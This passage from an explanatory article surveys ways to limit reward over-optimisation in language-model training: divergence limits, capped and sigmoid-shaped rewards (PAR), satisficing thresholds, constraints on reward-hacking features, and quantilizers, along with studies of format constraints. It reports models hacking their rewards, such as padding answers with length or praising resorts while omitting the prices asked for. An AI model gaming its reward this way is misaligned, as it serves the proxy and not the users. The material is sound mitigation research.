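For heavy-tailed proxies, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which gives much more weight to large increases in an output's probability. One version takes the logarithm of the average ratio of new probability to reference probability, whereas the KL divergence averages the logarithms of the ratios. In the heavy-tailed example, this version is 11.5 at a threshold of 1,000 and 16.1 at 100,000, so it rises as exploitation becomes more extreme, while the KL divergence falls. For a broad class of reward distributions, a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence also limits how far the average proxy score can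 rise, whether or not the outputs improve.

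## Changing the shape of the target

The methods in the previous section leave the proxy unchanged and limit how far the generator can optimize for it. Developers can also change the proxy so that, beyond some point, more of a feature adds little or nothing to the score.

### Five shapes

Suppose a developer wants answers of about 200 words. The table gives five ways to score the word count, with made-up settings.

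| Shape | Score | 100 words | 200 words | 300 words | 600 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise | words ÷ 200 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| Hit an exact value | 1 − (distance from 200) ÷ 200 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Stay in a range | 1 − (distance outside 150–300) ÷ 200 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| Pass a threshold | 1 if at least 200 words, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
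| Earn less for each further gain | 1 − e^(−words ÷ 200) | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.95 |

An exact target of 200 words penalises a 230-word answer even if the question needs 230 words. A range that includes 230 avoids this. A threshold of 200 words treats a 199-word answer the same as an empty one, so it provides no guidance for training until some answers reach it. A cap avoids this problem if credit rises steadily with length until the cap.

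Diminishing returns never remove the incentive to add words. If nothing else counts, the longest answer still scores highest, and best-of-n picks the same candidate as it would under the plain word count. The curve affects the choice only when length is weighed against something else. Suppose each extra word lowers some other score by 0.001 points. The plain word count adds 0.005 points per word, so a longer answer always has a higher total. Under diminishing returns, the total stops rising at about 322 words.

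### Where to put a cap

In the three-quality example, a writer divides 12 units of effort among qualities a, b and c, and the proxy counts only a and b. Suppose the writer starts with 1 unit in a, 1 in b and 10 in c, then moves effort from c equally to a and b, and stops when the proxy reaches a cap.

| Cap on the proxy | a, b, c | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.25, 2.25, 7.5 | 5.74 |
| 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 6.00 |
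| 4.8 | 5.76, 5.76, 0.48 | 5.49 |
| None | 6, 6, 0 | 4.90 |

Each of these caps is better than none, but the developer can't tell from the proxy's values alone that 4 is a better cap than 4.8. That takes information from outside the proxy, such as a held-out judge's scores. A cap above 4.90 would have no effect, just as the legal model's length cap had none because it was higher than the token limit allowed.

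A cap removes a writer's incentive to exceed it, but doesn't penalize a writer who is already above it. With a cap of 4, the allocation 6, 6, 0 gets the same full score as 4, 4, 4, so a writer who started at 6, 6, 0 could stay there.

A well-placed cap on the proxy score can still raise average quality more than a KL penalty alone. In the earlier example with three kinds of output, exploiting outputs scored 5 on the proxy and good ones scored 2, and no penalty weight raised average quality above 1.18. If a cap limits every score to 2, exploiting outputs lose their advantage over good ones. Average quality is then 1.44 at β = 0.5 and approaches 1.98 as the penalty weakens. With a cap of 4, exploiting outputs keep a 2-point lead and still make up most of the output if the penalty is weak enough.

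### Rewards that level off

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, argue that a reward should have an upper limit, and that it should rise fast at first and then level off. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares the reward model's score for an answer with its score for the starting model's answer to the same prompt:

reward = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score − starting model's score))

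This S-shaped curve, a *sigmoid*, gives the Bradley-Terry probability that the new answer is preferred. Equal scores give 0.5, a three-point lead gives 0.95, and a six-point lead gives 0.998. The first three points therefore add about ten times as much as the next three.

Fu and colleagues give two reasons for this shape. First, PPO trains a second network, the *critic*, to predict future reward, and very large rewards make its predictions unstable. Second, high scores are less reliable. The reward model's preference for the new answers matched an outside judge's win rate up to about 0.8, but less closely above that. The sigmoid's slope at 0.8 is still 64% of its maximum, so PAR continues to encourage higher scores after they become less reliable.

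In the main test, they trained Google's small Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass over about 33,000 examples. DeepSeek-V3 then compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's on the AlpacaEval benchmark, with a correction for length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of the mean | 0.0% |
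| Logarithm of a sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

The model trained on the raw score wrote answers more than twice as long as the starting model's. In another experiment with raw scores, a model was asked to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas. It praised Caribbean beaches and resorts at length but gave no prices in the excerpt that Fu and colleagues print.

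These results support an upper limit more clearly than levelling off. The rescaled score rises in a straight line, yet it did almost as well as PAR. Its win rate did fall during a second pass over the data, while PAR's did not. Clipping also imposes a limit, but it failed completely. If it used a running mean, as another tested method did, the limit would have risen with the scores it was supposed to contain. Fixed limits did help, and lower ones reduced over-optimisation more.

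PAR also effectively strengthens the KL penalty. The sigmoid's slope is never more than a quarter, so an extra point of raw score adds at most 0.25 to the reward, while the penalty for drifting stays the same. The win rate also improved when Fu and colleagues raised the penalty weight from 0.01 to 0.1 without a sigmoid. The AlpacaEval comparison doesn't include that version, so it can't show how much of PAR's lead comes from the shape of the curve.

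The 0.1% figure also comes from a model trained far past its best point. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the win rate of the best saved version. It mainly keeps the win rate high for longer, so the choice of when to stop training matters less.

On a second dataset, the raw reward drove Gemma2-9B's win rate to zero, while PAR kept training stable. Qwen3-4B-Base improved steadily with either reward. The benefit was smaller under GRPO. Llama 3.1-8B's win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 with the raw reward and ended near 0.62 with PAR. Qwen did slightly better with the raw reward (0.84) than with PAR (0.81).

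Fu and colleagues take the smaller benefit as support for their explanation, since GRPO has no critic to destabilise. Another cause may be that GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies the small differences between rewards on the flat part of the curve and so undoes much of the flattening.

Two of the researchers also judged 200 comparisons. They preferred the PAR-trained model's answers to the starting model's about 70% of the time, close to the automatic judge's 68.5%. They did not judge answers from models trained on the raw reward.

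### Minimum standards for secondary qualities

In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon argued that people often settle for an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one on every count. This is called *satisficing*. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies the idea during text generation with a method called SITAlign. The method maximises one main score, such as helpfulness, minus a KL penalty, and requires the expected value of each secondary score, such as harmlessness, to reach a threshold.

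Before each token, SITAlign takes the model's 10 leading candidates and estimates how a finished answer that continued with each of them would score. It then sets the probabilities by this rule:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp((main score + λ × secondary score) ÷ β)

The weight λ on the secondary quality is zero if the answer is already on course to meet the threshold, and positive otherwise. An ordinary weighted sum would push that quality up in both cases.

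To show that a threshold can be enough, the researchers scored a model's answers with a harmlessness reward model and divided the scores, which ran from −36 to 0, into six equal bands. They then asked GPT-4 how many answers in each band were harmless. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the answers scoring above −12 to be harmless. In the main tests, they set the thresholds so that GPT-4 would rate half the answers at least as good as the baseline model's on the secondary quality. The harmlessness threshold set this way was also −12.

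At this setting, SITAlign beat a weighted-sum method called MOD on helpfulness by 22.3%, measured by how often GPT-4 rated the answers at least as good as the baseline's. In a test with humour as the secondary quality, the gain was about 10%. Higher thresholds reduced helpfulness and brought diminishing gains in harmlessness.

However, MOD's answers scored higher on the secondary qualities, so part of the difference may be that the two methods balanced the qualities differently. A weighted sum with less weight on harmlessness might have been equally helpful. GPT-4 was not a held-out judge of the results, because it had also helped set the thresholds. The threshold applies to an expected score, so individual answers can still fall below it. The main score has no cap, and *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves the effect on over-optimisation to future work.

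Constraints of this kind appeared earlier in training. Moskovitz and colleagues proposed them in 2023 as a remedy for over-optimisation, and Fu and colleagues say their method keeps optimisation within regions where the reward model is reliable.

In a newer test, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026, *IR³*) compared a constraint with a simple limit on the reward. They reconstructed what a model's training had rewarded by comparing its answers from before and after training. They then split the reconstructed reward into features and flagged those that were unusually strong in known examples of reward hacking. Further training maximised the rest of the reward while keeping the flagged part below a limit, typically 10–20% of its original level. The penalty increased automatically whenever the flagged part exceeded that limit and decreased otherwise.

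In a test of bias towards long answers, the constrained model had a win rate of 68.5% at matched length, compared with 53.8% for clipping the reward and 50% for ordinary PPO. But unlike clipping, the constraint needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of reward hacking, so it can't limit a kind of hacking that nobody has yet recognised.

### Quantilizers

The theoretical precursor of these methods is the *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed as a safer alternative to a maximiser. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer takes an ordinary distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by score, and picks at random from the top fraction q instead of choosing the best.

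A quantilizer guarantees that the expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm of acting at random from the ordinary distribution. If q is 10%, every action in the top tenth becomes ten times as likely and all others become impossible, so the expected value of any harm that can't be negative rises at most tenfold. This holds even if nobody knows what the harm is or how to measure it.

Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, with a factor of n, but it needs a larger factor to reach the same average rank. A random pick from the top 10% of outputs beats 95% of all outputs on average, with a factor of 10. Best-of-n needs n = 19, and therefore a factor of 19, to match that average.

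The earlier example of rare faults also shows the difference. One output in 1,000 had a fault that added a huge number of points to its proxy score, while true quality ranged from 0 to 10.

| Random pick from | Chance of a faulty output | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1% | 9.46 |
| Top 3% | 3.3% | 9.69 |
| Top 1% | 10% | 9.46 |
| Top 0.1% | 100% | 5.00 |

Generating more candidates doesn't change these figures, whereas best-of-n almost always picked a faulty output at n = 10,000. But q has to be well above the share of faulty outputs, which the proxy doesn't reveal. The agent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) chooses at random among all states whose observed reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above a threshold. This threshold similarly depends on how many states could have a false reward. If at most 4 of 100 states could, the threshold is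 1 − √(4 ÷ 100) = 0.8.

MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Repetition weakens the guarantee because each choice from the top 10% can make an action 10 times as likely as it would ordinarily be, so five successive choices can make a particular sequence 100,000 times as likely. A text generator should therefore apply the method to whole answers rather than to each token.

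*Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that an agent using this method has no special reason to keep using it when it improves itself or builds other agents. A related worry is that a quantilizer might hand its decisions to a maximiser. MIRI answers that the quantilizer will avoid doing so if that choice is rare enough in the ordinary distribution.

### Strict and loose format instructions

Prompts can also set strict or loose requirements. Most controlled studies of this concern formats such as JSON, which programs use to exchange labelled data. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave models school mathematics problems and asked for answers in free text, JSON of any kind, or JSON with specified fields. The table shows average accuracy over several versions of each prompt.

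| Model | Free text | Any JSON | Specified fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% |

The looser requirement did much less harm. Some of the loss came from broken formatting, since about 60% of Haiku's JSON answers to these problems were invalid. In another task, when a setting forced GPT-3.5 Turbo to write JSON, it always put the answer field before the reasoning field, so it answered before reasoning. The same setting often helped on classification tasks, which have a short list of possible answers.

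*Say What You Mean* (Kurt, November 2024) disputed the findings. Kurt works for .txt, a company whose business is *structured generation*, in which a program blocks every token that would break the required format. The original free-text and JSON prompts differed, and one JSON prompt told the model to "use the tool" without describing a tool or mentioning JSON. With a better prompt, identical in both conditions, Llama 3 8B scored 73% when the format was not enforced and 77% when it was. The test had 150 questions, so the gain is only about six answers, but the result does show that the original drop to below 10% on this task was mostly due to the prompt.

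In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. Across six open models, accuracy averaged 61.5% with free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when a program also enforced it. Asking for LaTeX, a typesetting format, lowered ratings of writing quality by 5 to 16 points, and the loss remained after they stripped out the markup. Asking for a format barely lowered the reasoning test scores of three newer closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5.

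The loss seems connected to length. Formatted answers were usually shorter than free ones, by a median of 162 tokens. Correct answers were most likely to become wrong when the format shortened or lengthened them most.

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) found that the amount of required structure also matters. On hard mathematics problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 90.3% when the JSON required only a reasoning field and an answer, but 55.3% when it required a long list of nested fields. With the long list, 49% of its answers hit the limit of 2,048 tokens, the same problem that probably removed the legal model's answers. When the limit was raised to 8,192, accuracy with the long list rose to 84.0%.

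Cut-off answers can't explain every drop, because GPT-4o-mini scored 28 points lower with the long list without reaching the limit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93% with the long list in the original test but 60% and 63% in later repeats, which Fan attributes to changes in the provider's service. Fan also cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

Findings on how enforcement affects accuracy are mixed. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, found that accuracy was the same or better with enforcement when the prompt and expected format were the same with and without it. But *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that enforcement lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 25.3 points and Qwen3-8B's by 1.2. The effect evidently depends on the model and probably on the software and the required fields, so developers need to test their own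 combination.

None of these studies isolates the effect of softer wording or of a word limit. Tam and colleagues' looser prompt removed a requirement instead of stating it more gently, and Ahmed compared two different methods, a plain style instruction and n-gram steering. A proper test of wording would state the same requirement once as an order and once as advice, then measure both compliance and the quality of the answers.

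### When a hard limit is right

Some features are real requirements. Code with a syntax error doesn't run, and a court can reject a filing that exceeds its word limit, however good the argument. A small overrun is then as bad as a large one, so a pass-or-fail rule suits these requirements better than a gradual penalty. Such a rule still differs from a hard target, because once the output passes, nothing else about the feature earns credit, including how close it is to the limit.

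Enforcing a format can be worth a small loss of accuracy. In Lee and colleagues' tests, it raised the share of validly formatted answers from 55.7% to 92.2% and lowered average accuracy by 1.6 points. If another program has to read the output, the extra valid answers matter far more than the lost accuracy.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that enforcing a rule can't lower the probability of the right answer if that answer satisfies the rule and the reasoning before it stays the same. Suppose a model would write "42" with a probability of 60%, "forty-two" with 30% and "41" with 10%. A rule that allows only digits removes "forty-two" and raises "42" to 60 ÷ 70, or about 86%. Nguyen and colleagues count "forty-two" as wrong because it breaks the rule, which makes sense only if the format is a real requirement.

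An answer can pass the rule and still be wrong. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that small models can produce a wrong answer in a valid format. In an extreme case from Lee and colleagues, GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score fell 59 points when a program enforced XML, another data format. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints."

Developers can reduce this risk by applying the rule only to the final answer. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) lets the model reason freely until it produces a trigger token, then enforces the format. Lee and colleagues had models answer in free text and then reformat it in a second step. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons with single-step formatting and worsened it in 2.

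The rule must also allow every correct answer. Kurt's test asked for the last letters of four names, and the enforced format allowed exactly four capital letters. If the test had used five names, the same rule would have made a correct answer impossible.
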